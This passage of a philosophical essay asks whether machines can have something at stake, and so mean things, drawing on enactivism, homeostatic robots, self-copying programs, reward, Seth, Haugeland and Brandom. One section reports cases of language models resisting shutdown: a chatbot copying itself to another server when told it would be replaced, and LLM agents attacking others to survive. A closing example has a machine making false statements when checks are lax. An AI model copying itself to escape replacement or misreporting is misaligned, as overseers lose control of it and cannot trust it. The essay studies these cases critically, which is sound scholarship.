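Even if sugar is good for a bacterium, the bacterium may have no state that could be true or false about sugar. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who call themselves radical enactivists, raise this objection to sense-making. As Kee reports, they accept that simple organisms respond to particular things in their surroundings, but deny that these responses have content, because a response can regularly occur with sugar without specifying how the world must be for the response to be correct. They think content arises only with language and shared human practices. Michael Wheeler also points out that it is unclear how human existence is supposed to be an enriched version of what bacteria have.

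Hutto and Myin may be wrong to limit content to people with language, since Millikan's theory gives the frog's signal content without language. But they are right that value and content are different. Radiation is bad for a person who doesn't know it is there. Someone can also feel vaguely uncomfortable and shift in their chair without any belief about what is wrong. Conversely, the Othello network's record of the board can be wrong about a square without anything bad happening to the network.

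Enactivists can reply that by "meaning" they always meant significance, as when a drought means something to a farmer, and not content. Kee defends this use for animals that feel, because it helps explain how an animal experiences its situation. But on this reading, the stakes argument leaves open whether a machine's states are about anything or can be false.

Jonas's account of moving animals suggests how significance and content might be connected. Suppose a hungry fox digs where it heard a mouse under the snow, but the mouse has gone. Because the food is out of reach, the fox has to act on an expectation, and the expectation can be wrong. Its hunger explains why it digs and why finding nothing is bad for it. But the expectation is false because the prey is missing, as it was when the frog lunged at a shadow.

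## Whether a machine could have something to lose

The stakes argument assumes that software has nothing at stake. That is hard to dispute for a spreadsheet, but researchers have designed machines that regulate their own condition, self-copying programs have arisen from random code, and language models have acted to avoid being switched off. To judge these cases, we need to separate three things people can mean when they say a machine needs energy.

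### Labels, power and self-maintenance

A character in a computer game may have a number labelled "energy" that falls when the character runs and rises when it eats. When the number reaches zero, the program deletes the character. If the programmer renamed the number "charm", the program would work exactly as before. The computer running the game physically depends on power and stops if someone unplugs it, however much "energy" the character has left. A bacterium differs from both because it keeps itself alive through its own activity, using its food to rebuild the machinery with which it finds and uses food.

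*Is Metabolism Necessary?* (Boden, 1998) distinguishes three senses of "metabolism". In the weakest sense, it means only dependence on energy, which is true of any running program. In a stronger sense, an individual has its own limited store of energy to use for what it does. In the strongest sense, which is the one biologists use, the individual must also use energy to build and maintain its body.

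Two of Boden's examples show that the more lifelike system is not always the one that depends on a real supply of energy. Around 1950, Grey Walter built robot "tortoises" that roamed the floor and stopped what they were doing to recharge their batteries. In the computer game *Creatures*, characters called norns have 255 simulated chemicals, including models of glucose, toxins and antibodies. The norns seem much more like living things, but their chemistry consists entirely of labelled numbers. The tortoises had a real store of energy that could run out, although they did nothing to build or repair their bodies.

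### Machines built to need something

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building vulnerable robots. Artificial intelligence researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and Man and Damasio ask whose goals these are. Sims (2022) illustrates the problem in *Self-Concern Across Scales* by describing a machine that recognises threatening dogs 99 per cent of the time but does nothing to avoid being damaged by one.

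Man and Damasio's answer is homeostasis, the regulation of internal conditions within a range compatible with life. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes their plan as one in which a robot would sense danger to its own existence and would then need feelings to deal with it. A soft body suits this plan because it can be damaged and can carry sensors that detect the damage. The robot's condition would then be a physical state of its body, not just a label. But whether the robot kept itself in existence would depend on what it could do about the damage, since detecting a tear doesn't repair it.

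In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tried out part of the idea in software. Their network learns to recognise handwritten digits, which also affect its learning rate, the number that controls how much each example changes the network. The digits 0 to 4 lower the rate and 5 to 9 raise it. At regular intervals, such as every 100 digits, the program simulates learning from recent examples at the old rate and at the rate the current digit would produce. If the new rate gives better accuracy, the program "ingests" the digit and adopts that rate.

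The researchers then made the task unstable by repeatedly swapping the labels of two digits, so that, for example, the correct answer for a picture of a 0 became "nine". Without swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate did slightly better than the homeostatic one. With a swap every 100 digits, the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the homeostatic network kept improving. Man and colleagues did not compare the homeostatic network with standard methods of adjusting learning rates, so the experiment doesn't show that homeostasis is the best way to get this benefit.

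They compare the network to someone who has to tell coffee from beer while also needing a drink to stay alert. In their published pseudocode, however, the effect on the learning rate depends on the label the network gives the digit, not on the actual digit. If the network mistakes a 3 for an 8, the program tries the increase that goes with an 8, whereas someone who mistakes beer for coffee still gets the effects of beer. A mistake is less dangerous for the network than the comparison suggests, because the label only determines whether the program tries a higher or lower rate.

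The learning rate does more than a game character's "energy", because it controls how the network changes. But if the rate fell to zero, the network would lose its ability to adapt without falling apart, and nothing the network does keeps it in existence.

### Habits that sustain themselves

Building a robot that metabolises has proved difficult. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) describes an alternative, first proposed by Di Paolo, in which a robot's patterns of sensing and moving sustain themselves. It cites Matthew Egbert and Xabier Barandiaran, who modelled habits that grow stronger with repetition and fade without it.

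Suppose a robot has a habit of turning left when it sees a lamp on its left. Turning makes it circle the lamp, which keeps the lamp on its left, and each turn strengthens the habit. If someone takes the lamp away, the habit fades. Like any other robot, it depends on power, but its activity also sustains the habit.

It is less clear that the habit's survival is good for the robot. Smoking, for example, is a habit that sustains itself while harming the smoker. Kiverstein and colleagues could answer that the agent is a whole network of habits that support one another, so losing the network would end that agent even if the hardware survived. This resembles Bickhard's suggestion that a robot might have a stake in preserving what it has learned.

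In a simulation, though, a habit fades only because a programmer wrote a rule that makes it fade. The programmer could preserve the habit simply by deleting the rule, whereas a cell's proteins decay without any such rule. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Di Paolo imagines a robot with a more physical problem. Its skills weaken unless it uses them, but using them can make it overheat, and it needs those same skills to restore its temperature and energy. If someone gave this robot a task, it might ask to postpone it until the next day.

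Kiverstein and colleagues hope to describe such agents with the free energy principle, a mathematical framework according to which living things act to stay within the states expected of them. They acknowledge that the same mathematics can describe swinging pendulums, so a system that fits it doesn't necessarily have anything at stake. They therefore look for systems that choose actions based on the expected results.

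### Gliders and programs that copy themselves

Some patterns in computers maintain themselves although nobody gave them an energy level or a target. The best-known example comes from the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each "alive" or "dead". A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All the cells update at the same time, in repeated steps.

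The glider is an arrangement of five live cells that passes through four shapes and returns to its original one a little further along a diagonal. The cognitive scientist Randall Beer analysed it as a simple model of a self-maintaining unit. At each step, its cells produce the next stage of the pattern. Beer worked out which changes to its surroundings the glider can survive and which destroy it.

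A physicist studying this world could object that gliders aren't real, because the rules mention only cells. Antikythera's *Survival*, a chapter from a book by the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, answers that gliders are real because recognising one lets us predict what will happen next. That seems a good reason to call the glider real, but being useful to an observer doesn't give it anything to lose. On an empty, endless board, a glider would continue forever without taking anything in. It can be destroyed, as a rock can, but it never runs down, and it does nothing to avoid a collision.

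The programs in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) compete with one another. The researchers filled a computer's memory with 131,072 strings of 64 random characters each. In each round, the computer joined strings into pairs, ran each pair as a single program that could rewrite itself, and then separated the halves. Only 10 of the 256 possible characters were instructions, and the researchers did not reward the programs for anything.

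Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of runs, and about as often without random mutations. They took over in only 3 of 1,000 runs that lasted 128 rounds, so they were probably not there from the start. The researchers concluded that they arose mainly because programs interacted and modified themselves. But in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, no self-copying programs appeared even after billions of executions.

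The same team later revised part of this conclusion in *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), using a test that could recognise a self-copying program before it spread. With interaction, the first one appeared after an average of 5 million programs. With completely random strings, it took 29 million, but with random strings in which about half the characters were instructions, it took only 450,000. Interaction is therefore what allows self-copying programs to take over, but it is not an especially good way to find them.

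A self-copying program can be destroyed. If the computer puts it second in a pair, the first program may overwrite it. But if nothing overwrites or mutates it, it stays in memory without doing any work. Copying preserves the kind of program, not the individual, much as a honeybee's sting can preserve the colony but not the bee. On Millikan's theory, the copying instructions may have a function, since they are there because earlier copies of them worked, but that function would not serve any need of the individual program.

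### Whether life is computation

In *Is Life a Form of Computation?*, Agüera y Arcas concludes that DNA is literally a program. He relies on the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed how a machine could reproduce by following coded instructions. The machine reads the instructions to build a copy of itself, and it copies the instructions too. Cells do something similar with DNA, in which one three-letter code, for example, makes the cell add a particular component to a protein.

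He adds that computation doesn't depend on any particular material, because any general-purpose computer can imitate any other. In 1994, a computer finally ran von Neumann's design, which took 63 billion steps to make one copy of itself. He also suggests that anything that copies itself among other living things will need to respond to its surroundings and make predictions (reported in Cashin-Garbutt, 2025, *Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?*). If so, life would tend to produce anticipation, though the experiments with random code only looked for copying.

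The usual reply is that a simulated metabolism metabolises nothing, just as simulated photosynthesis, in Lerchner's example, produces no glucose. Boden says the same of the glucose in *Creatures*, and Harnad argues more generally in *12 Points on Confusing Virtual Reality with Reality* that a simulation only manipulates symbols that people can interpret as a model of something. Machines that compute the same thing don't necessarily do everything else alike. Agüera y Arcas seems to accept some of this, because *Survival* says that computation needs energy and a living thing needs matter to build itself.

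The reply is right about metabolism, but a program can really carry out some of the processes it simulates. Boden says that words such as "eat" and "hungry" strictly need quotation marks when applied to norns, but that "learn" does not, because norns really do change their behaviour through experience. If having something to lose is like learning, and consists in how a system is organised, then a program might have it. But a program can't have it if it is like eating and consists in the upkeep of a body.

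In a simulation by Milan Zeleny, about twenty rules govern simulated molecules that form a closed membrane, trap the molecules needed to make more of it, and repair it when it breaks. Boden reports that the simulation satisfies the abstract definition of autopoiesis, but that Maturana and Varela deny it is alive because it does not produce itself in physical space. The membrane decays because a rule makes it decay. Someone who thinks the simulated cell has something to lose can answer that the rules govern it just as chemistry governs us. The computer has no stake in the membrane, since it runs equally well whether the membrane holds or breaks. But that doesn't settle whether the simulated cell has a stake, unless we already know that stakes require a physical body.

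### Whether reward is good for the agent

The reward in reinforcement learning is a number that the program receives after it acts. Butlin counts programs trained this way as agents, but a program could be an agent in that sense without being better off when it succeeds.

In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) ask whether a system evaluates its own behaviour and whether the standard it uses is its own. A classifier trained on labelled pictures meets neither condition. A thermostat can register how far the room is from a target temperature, but someone else sets the target. A reinforcement learner can evaluate a whole course of action by its delayed consequences, which Rafiee and Sutton consider an important step. However, its designers choose what earns reward. Some programs reward themselves for learning to predict or control their surroundings better, but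 Rafiee and Sutton don't think even these programs have a standard that is fully their own.

Changing the heating device's rewards suggests that reward only shapes behaviour. Suppose the device receives 1 for every hour the room is between 19 and 21 degrees, and 0 for every other hour. An engineer then subtracts 10 from every reward, so a comfortable hour earns −9 and an uncomfortable one −10. The total for every possible day falls by 240, so the best way to run the heater stays the same. If reward were good for the device in itself, the value of a perfect day would have fallen from 24 to −216, even though the device's behaviour and condition had not changed.

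Engineers also commonly stop giving rewards after training. The Sokoban network can keep solving puzzles without receiving any more rewards, though its behaviour still reflects the ones it received during training.

That designers choose the standard doesn't settle the question by itself, because people didn't choose to enjoy sweet things either. But sugar helps maintain the body of the person who enjoys it. If an engineer rewarded the heating device for cold rooms instead, cold would become its target and do the device no more good than warmth did.

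Designers can, however, connect reward to a machine's real condition. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, reviews systems that use a rule of roughly this form:

reward = task reward − *λ* × (cost of leaving the safe range)

The safe range might be for battery charge or temperature, and the designer chooses the number *λ*. Suppose a delivery is worth 5 and making it on a low battery carries a penalty of 4. If *λ* is 1, the robot gains 1 by making the delivery. If *λ* is 2, it loses 3, so it does better to recharge. The battery runs down at the same rate whichever value the designer chooses.

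Candia-Rivera suggests that the extra term may stop success at a task from compensating for severe internal damage. Subtraction alone doesn't guarantee this, since a delivery worth 20 would outweigh the penalty even with *λ* at 2. Candia-Rivera does not credit such systems with concern for their own existence and calls what they have "computational proxies". Reward can lead a robot to protect its battery, but the robot would depend on the battery even without the reward.

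### Models that resist being switched off

In 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, described a test in which a chatbot copied itself to another server after researchers told it that it would be replaced. He took this to show that it really didn't want to be shut down. Quanta Magazine's essay disputes this interpretation, citing the transcripts. The researchers had instructed the model to promote renewable energy at all costs, and the test included a message saying that the company was replacing it because the company no longer shared that aim. According to the essay, the model cared because a human had told it to.

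But the researchers told the model to care about renewable energy, not about itself. Hinton's argument is about cases like this. He told Quanta Magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it, so it will adopt survival as a goal. He also made the stronger claim that such systems want to survive "like we do". The instructions count against that claim, because the model's apparent interest in continuing depended on a task.

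The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replies that someone who goes to fetch coffee doesn't start accumulating all the world's resources or making sure that nobody can stop them. This is a good objection to the idea that every goal leads to a pursuit of power, but a weaker one to Hinton's more modest claim, since the person fetching coffee still looks before crossing the road. Mitchell also points out that nobody expects a video generator to resist being shut off. But Hinton's argument applies only to a system that can anticipate being stopped, predict that its task would suffer and act on the prediction.

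Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested models without giving them a task. Each model controlled agents on a simulated 30-by-30 grid. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and gained 50 when it found food. The researchers told the agents that they would die if their energy ran out and that they could kill others to take their energy, but did not tell them to survive.

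In one experiment, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked in 50 per cent. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83 per cent. When the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests there were only six trials of each kind, so some differences could be due to chance.

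In another experiment, the researchers told agents to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When poison lay in the way and the agents were warned that stepping on it would soon kill them, four models complied in only a third of trials, and three still complied every time. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the refusals as putting survival before the task, but the models may have refused because they judged the task impossible, since an agent that died on the way couldn't collect the treasure. The three models that always went ahead averaged about seven steps north, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path, so the poison may have stopped them before they reached the treasure.

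Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to survive. This explanation is plausible and doesn't require the models to have anything at stake. The "energy" was a labelled number, and when an agent died, the model that controlled it was unharmed. The same model apparently controlled both the attacker and the victim.

### Survival as a means and as the source of goals

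Hinton and the enactivists mean different things by a goal of survival. For Hinton, a system needs to continue existing to complete its task. For enactivists, a living thing has to keep itself going, and its other goals come from this need. Di Paolo says a system that really cared would put its own existence before anyone else's goals. Dennett's hibernation robot starts out with the kind of goal Hinton describes, since it protects itself only to protect the sleeper.

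Observers could distinguish these by keeping the task the same and changing what shutdown would do to it. Imitation of human writing is a further possibility, and it should depend more on how researchers describe the situation:

| Situation | Survival serves the task | Survival comes first | Imitation of human writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is finished | no reason to resist | still resists | depends on the wording |
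| A replacement would do the task equally well | no reason to resist | still resists | depends on the wording |
| Shutdown would help the task | accepts shutdown | still resists | depends on the wording |
| Only the description changes, for example to a game | same behaviour | same behaviour | behaviour may change |

GPT-4o's response to the word "game" fits imitation best, though a model might reasonably conclude that less was at risk in a game. The renewable energy test doesn't distinguish imitation from trying to survive for the sake of the task, because the replacement would not have shared the model's aim. A more informative test would tell the model that its replacement would pursue the same aim equally well.

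Even resistance in all these situations would not show that a system meets the enactivists' requirement. Engineers could train a program to keep itself running by rewarding it for every extra hour. It might then protect its existence for its own sake, although it would not fall apart if it stopped protecting itself. Conversely, some living things give up their lives for others. Researchers would therefore also have to examine whether the system's activity maintains the system. Quanta Magazine's essay points out that a language model's output does not maintain the model. Its numbers stay the same even if it produces the wrong words.

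### Copying, pausing and restoring

It is hard to say what would count as a program's death. When a conversation with a chatbot ends, the trained network remains. If someone deletes one copy of the network, others may still be running. Someone can also pause a program, save its complete state and resume it years later on another machine.

Some organisms can pause, as machines can. Boden says we don't regard an inactive spore as dead, even if its metabolism has stopped completely, as long as it could start again in suitable conditions. Maturana and Varela are stricter and hold that a living system that stops producing itself has died. If Boden is right, a program's ability to survive a pause doesn't show that it has nothing to lose.

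Copying matters more to Hinton's argument, because if a program's only goal is to complete its task, a copy with the same goal can complete it just as well. But a copy wouldn't help something that needs to go on existing itself, just as a starving person stays hungry when their twin eats.

Some enactivists conclude that programs can't be precarious because people can "resurrect" them. In *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues reply that large language models often can't repeat a run exactly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 and then adding another 4 gives 1,000, but adding the two 4s first and then adding 1,000 gives 1,010. Processors working in parallel don't always finish in the same order, and a deep network can amplify the rounding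 differences into a different answer. Karelin and colleagues infer that such runs are to some degree "mortal".

This shows that a run can be unique, but a unique thing, such as the way a particular wave breaks, need not have anything to lose. A user who has saved a conversation can also continue it, even if the model would not produce the same words again from the beginning. Karelin and colleagues propose that randomness counts only if removing it would change how well the system behaves. They also say that engineers tolerate randomness because repeatable methods are usually slower, which suggests that much of it is a by-product of speed.

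A stronger case would be a machine whose abilities could not be copied. In what Hinton calls mortal computation, a program is so closely tied to its hardware that it can't run on any other. If the hardware failed, the machine would lose everything it had learned. If the machine also had to work to keep that hardware from failing, it would have much more in common with the bacterium than a chatbot does.

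## Feeling, caring and commitment as other kinds of stakes

A machine that had to work to keep its hardware from failing would have something to lose, but it might not mind losing it. Some authors think things matter to a system only if it can feel good or bad, or only if it cares about who it is and whether it gets things right. Others look for the stakes in people's dealings with one another, because anyone who makes a claim has to answer for it.

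### Feelings as reports on the body

Antonio Damasio, who proposed vulnerable robots with Kingson Man, regards feelings as positive and negative signals of a living body's success or failure in the effort to survive and flourish, according to Noema's *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*. A shortage of water endangers a person's body even if nobody notices it, but thirst makes the shortage unpleasant, so the person looks for a drink. Drought also harms wheat, but if things matter only to creatures with feelings, it doesn't matter to the wheat.

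In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio described a patient he called Elliot, who had lost part of his frontal lobes to a brain tumour. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests and could work out the likely consequences of an action. But he felt little, even about his own misfortunes, and he made ruinous decisions. His case is good evidence that feelings help people choose. It also suggests that a person can mean things without feeling much at the time, since Elliot understood what his doctors asked him. But he had felt normally for most of his life, including when he learned to speak, so his case doesn't show whether a being that had never felt anything could mean anything.

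### Seth's case for tying consciousness to life

If feelings are what make things matter, the next question is whether a machine could have them. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) argues for biological naturalism, the view that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are.

Seth starts from the theory that the brain perceives by guessing. It predicts the signals it will receive, compares them with the ones that arrive, and reduces the difference by revising the guess or by acting. The brain uses guesses about the outside world mainly to find out what is there, and guesses about the body mainly to control it. For example, when someone stands up, their blood pressure has to rise for a moment or they would faint, and the predicted pressure works as a target. Seth thinks this difference in purpose explains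 why a chair seems to have a shape and a location, whereas an emotion feels good or bad.

The heating device also has a target, so this is not yet a reason to deny feelings to machines. Seth also argues that we can't separate a brain's processes from the material that carries them out. A nerve cell may fire partly to prevent harmful chemicals from building up inside it, in which case the same activity sends a signal and keeps the cell alive. A computer's program does not maintain its chips in this way. Seth also uses the free energy principle to connect prediction in the brain with metabolism in the cell, though he acknowledges its larger claims are disputed. He concludes that a conscious machine would have to be alive in some relevant sense, but not necessarily made of carbon compounds.

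Several commentators replied in the same journal. A blog post, *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, reports that Leonard Dung reduced the argument to two premises: only living systems can have a certain feature, and consciousness requires that feature. Dung finds no good reason in Seth's article to accept the second premise for any of the features it discusses. Matthias Michel points out that sponges and yeast also minimise free energy, and that people keep breathing and regulating their bodies under general anaesthesia, so these processes don't distinguish conscious states from unconscious ones.

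Michel's point doesn't refute Seth, because a necessary condition can be present without the effect. Wood needs oxygen to burn, but there is oxygen around logs that aren't burning. Chemists could show that fire needs oxygen by taking the oxygen away, but nobody can take the life out of a brain and leave everything else as it was, so Seth lacks the kind of evidence that would support his claim.

Other replies dispute the first premise. Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that a robot could produce and maintain itself, and that desktop computers arguably do so already. The claim about robots is plausible, but the claim about desktop computers is true only in a loose sense of "produce", since no computer makes its own processor. *Diverse Intelligence* adds that hybrids of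 evolved and engineered materials make it very unlikely that anyone can draw a convincing line between what could be conscious and what couldn't. Seth could answer that only the living version of each property counts, but he would then have to explain why.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, agrees with Seth about biology but thinks he gives prediction too large a role. A male funnel-web spider can live safely in his den for years, ambushing passing prey. To mate, he has to leave it and face many uncertainties, because no female will come to him. Staying would keep his body stable and his surroundings predictable, but he would leave no offspring. Corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea and never find out whether they timed it well.

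These animals are also a problem for the view that all stakes consist of survival or feeling. The spider risks his life for something other than survival. If a coral has something at stake when it spawns, a system can have something at stake without ever registering the outcome, let alone feeling pleased or disappointed by it.

### Whether a being that felt nothing could mean something

Seth's argument is about consciousness, so it supports the stakes argument only with the further premise that meaning requires consciousness. Searle's later connection principle would supply that premise. Even then, the argument would not show that meaning requires something at stake, because Seth counts any experience as conscious, whether or not it feels good or bad, and a being might see colours and hear sounds without caring about anything.

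Suppose a creature has lived among people for years without ever feeling anything. It reads "The last ferry leaves at six" and hurries to the harbour. When it finds the ferry gone, it checks whether its watch is slow. It seems to have expected a ferry and to have been wrong. The theories of Dretske and Millikan allow for this, and Coelho Mollo and Millière say in their post on *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a system can have states with content without being conscious.

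Anyone who thinks meaning requires feeling has to explain what feeling contributes to the content. One traveller may read the timetable with dread, and another may read it with hope because she would love to be stuck on the island, but both learn the same departure time. A defender could say that a reader needs the ability to feel, not any particular feeling, but it is hard to see how that ability helps make "six" mean six.

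Feeling matters more for words such as "dread". The creature could use that word much as a person blind from birth can use "red", drawing the right conclusions but missing something that others know. It would also be wrong about the ferry without suffering from missing it. So feeling may well be necessary for things to matter in one important sense, but that doesn't make it necessary for being right or wrong about them.

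### A rat up a trouser leg

The philosopher John Haugeland thought that understanding depends on caring. He remarked in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* quotes the stories he used to explain this. In one, a friend's white rat followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened the rat, and it ran so far up her trouser leg that any movement might have crushed it. She sheepishly let down her jeans and pulled the rat out, and delighted passers-by applauded.

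Most people find this funny, mainly, Haugeland says, because she was embarrassed. To be embarrassed, a person must have a sense of who they are that matters to them and that an incident can awkwardly compromise. He argued that even a translator must appreciate the embarrassment to choose the right German word for "sheepish", because German has different words for it depending on whether it means simple, stupid or bashful.

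Another of his examples is a fable of Aesop's in which a snake kills a farmer's son and the farmer cuts off the snake's tail. When the farmer later offers to make peace, the snake refuses, because neither of them can forget what he has lost. Both are alive, so a reader who thought only about survival would not understand the fable.

Translation now looks like a poor test. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, concedes that language models can handle ambiguity and background knowledge that the programs of Haugeland's day could not. One of Haugeland's test sentences was "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." ChatGPT correctly said that "it" was the raincoat, and explained that a wet bathtub would be no reason to leave a coat there.

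Lemelin nevertheless maintains that the models don't understand, and rejects the common comparison of artificial and human abilities to aeroplanes and birds, which both fly although only birds flap their wings. In Lemelin's view, caring changes what the other abilities are, rather than being one more that engineers could add, so what a model does with a text isn't really reading.

### What Heidegger meant by care

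This idea draws on Martin Heidegger, who used "care" for the basic structure of human existence. People find themselves in circumstances they didn't choose, busy with the matters at hand and heading towards something they might become. Their own existence is therefore always an issue for them. Lemelin's example is a biologist who studies cell division. She can recognise a dividing cell because she has inherited the standards of her field. She looks closely because her findings affect her plans, her self-respect and her place among other biologists.

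Unlike Jonas, Haugeland applied this description only to people and separated it from survival. If the biologist's whole field turned out to be mistaken, she would survive, but her way of making sense of her work and herself would collapse. Lemelin says that a being that understands must be able to face this kind of collapse, rather than biological death.

Haugeland connected caring with original meaning in an interview with Costas Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006). A state can be about something only if it can be wrong in a way that depends on that thing. Scientists take this risk by holding theories that rule out some experimental results. Someone who didn't care when a result conflicted with a theory couldn't be a scientist. Scientists usually resolve the conflict within the theory. When they can't, they need a deeper kind of responsibility, the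 readiness to give up the whole theory.

This is a good account of why science improves, but it sets a very high standard for meaning. A four-year-old who says "The cat is on the bed" means something about the cat without ever having had to consider giving up a whole way of understanding the world. Haugeland required the deeper responsibility only "at least sometimes and in some people", so perhaps the child can rely on the adults who have it. But if the child can mean something without having that responsibility, a machine might too, by relying on the same adults.

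Haugeland became more certain over time that machines couldn't care. In 1979 he wrote only that machines "at present" had no personality, so that nothing could really matter to them. In the interview he was confident that computational machines could never take responsibility. He argued that a person can refuse to follow a rule out of love or conscience, whereas a computer can't refuse to run its highest-priority program. But a person's nerve cells can't disobey the laws of chemistry either. Haugeland also answered the Chinese Room in the interview with a version of the systems reply, which applies to his own argument too. A processor can't refuse an instruction, but the system that contains it might still be able to reject a rule for a reason.

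### Reckoning and judgment

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist influenced by Haugeland, drew a related distinction between reckoning and judgment. Reckoning is the calculation that computers do, however powerful. Judgment is deliberate thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action, and it requires holding one's representations answerable to the world they are about.

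Suppose a hospital program calculates drug doses by weight, and someone has entered a child's weight as 200 kilograms instead of 20. The program's reckoning is faultless, but it recommends ten times the right dose. A nurse with judgment would look at the child, because she is concerned about the child rather than the record.

A programmer can add a rule that rejects a weight of 200 kilograms for a child. Smith could reply that this only adds another calculation, and that the next mistake will be one nobody foresaw. That objection is fair against fixed rules, but weaker against a system that detects an unexpected conflict and requests another weighing, because it checks its record against the child. Such a system might still not care what happens to the child, and for Smith judgment includes that care. He argued that neither machine learning nor the approaches expected to follow it would produce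 judgment, which is a weaker claim than saying that no machine could ever have it.

### Answering for what one says

For the American philosopher Robert Brandom, the stakes are social. He holds that anyone who asserts something undertakes a commitment. A neighbour who tells a driver that there is ice on the bridge is also committed to whatever follows from that, for example that the bridge is slippery. If the driver asks how she knows, she owes a reason. If she has one, she is entitled to her claim and the driver may repeat it on her authority. If not, she should withdraw it. People keep track of what everyone is committed and entitled to, which Brandom calls "scorekeeping". On his account, a sentence gets its meaning from its place in this practice.

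Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, applies this to language models. When a model outputs "There is ice on the bridge", Fenoglio holds that people do all the scorekeeping:

1. People alone enforce the standards by which the sentence counts as correct.
2. People alone are accountable if someone relies on it.
3. The sentence counts for something only if people take it up.

A more capable model would not change this, according to Fenoglio. It would only make it easier to forget.

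But drivers could all accept the sentence that there is ice on the bridge and all be wrong. People enforce standards of correctness, but the state of the bridge determines whether the sentence meets them. The third condition also fits conversation better than other uses. If a model runs a command that deletes a file, the file is gone even if nobody reads the command. Fenoglio could answer that this is an effect and not a move in a conversation. Fenoglio likewise says that conventions developed by groups of models among themselves count as norms only once people assess them.

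Suppose the driver replies that a lorry has just salted the bridge. The model withdraws its warning and the advice to take another road, which was based on that warning. It has kept track of what followed from its claim, which is a large part of what Brandom describes. But the model bears no consequences, and Fenoglio says that a participant must be open to challenge and sanction and must bear the consequences when others withdraw its entitlements. This requirement concerns the participant's position among others, so no test of the model's behaviour could show that the model meets it. *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"*, Belshaw's blog post on an essay by Pete Wolfendale, offers a description that suits this middle position.

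The consequence doesn't have to be painful. The boy who cried wolf lost his standing when the villagers stopped treating his shouts as reports. People also stop relying on a thermometer that gives false readings, but a thermometer can't defend its reading or question anybody else's. Participants in the practice Brandom describes must be able to hold each other to account. A language model can produce a defence or point out a contradiction in what a user says, but on Fenoglio's view it lacks a recognised position from which doing so counts.

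If that is all a program lacks, people might be able to supply it. A company feels nothing, yet a court can hold it to its promises and make it pay for a false advertisement. The comparison is imperfect, because people make the company's decisions and bear its losses. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

### A person who does not care whether she lives

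A patient who has become completely indifferent to her own survival can still understand a nurse who tells her, "Your tablets are in the blue cup." If the cup were empty, she would know the nurse had been wrong. So understanding a sentence doesn't require wanting to survive. An enactivist can accept this, because the patient's body still maintains itself whatever she wants. But her metabolism doesn't explain why the sentence is about a blue cup rather than a red one.

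Her understanding also does not depend on how she feels about the tablets. She may feel only tired, and the sentence would mean the same if she felt nothing for an hour.

The case is less awkward for Haugeland, because caring in his sense isn't a wish to stay alive. The patient may care very much whether her daughter has eaten. If she has stopped caring about everything, a follower of Heidegger can say that indifference is a way of relating to one's life, and that only a being able to care can be indifferent. This is reasonable, but it means that the ability to care is enough, even when she cares about nothing. A follower of Heidegger would then have to show that this ability gives her sentences their meaning, and doesn't just happen to occur in everyone who understands them.

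Brandom's account has the least difficulty with her. If she tells the nurse that she has taken the tablets, the nurse may ask her to explain why they are still in the cup. She is answerable for what she said even if she doesn't mind being caught out. But this makes commitment a thin kind of stake, since she can lose her standing without feeling the loss or caring about it.

### A machine that pays for false statements

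Suppose a machine gets 1 point for each statement that a checking program accepts, loses 4 for each one that it rejects as false, and gets 0 for staying silent. If the checker catches every falsehood and the machine assigns a statement a 70 per cent probability of being true, the expected score for making it is 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.5 points, so staying silent is better. If the checker accepts half of all falsehoods, a false statement loses only 1.5 points on average. The expected score is then 0.7 − 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.25 points, so making the statement is better.

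The statement is just as likely to be false in both cases. The machine becomes less careful because the checker does, which suggests it is responding to the penalty rather than the truth. On Damasio's and Seth's views, the penalty isn't unpleasant unless the machine can feel. Haugeland would add that someone who cared about the truth would keep looking for mistakes when nobody was checking.

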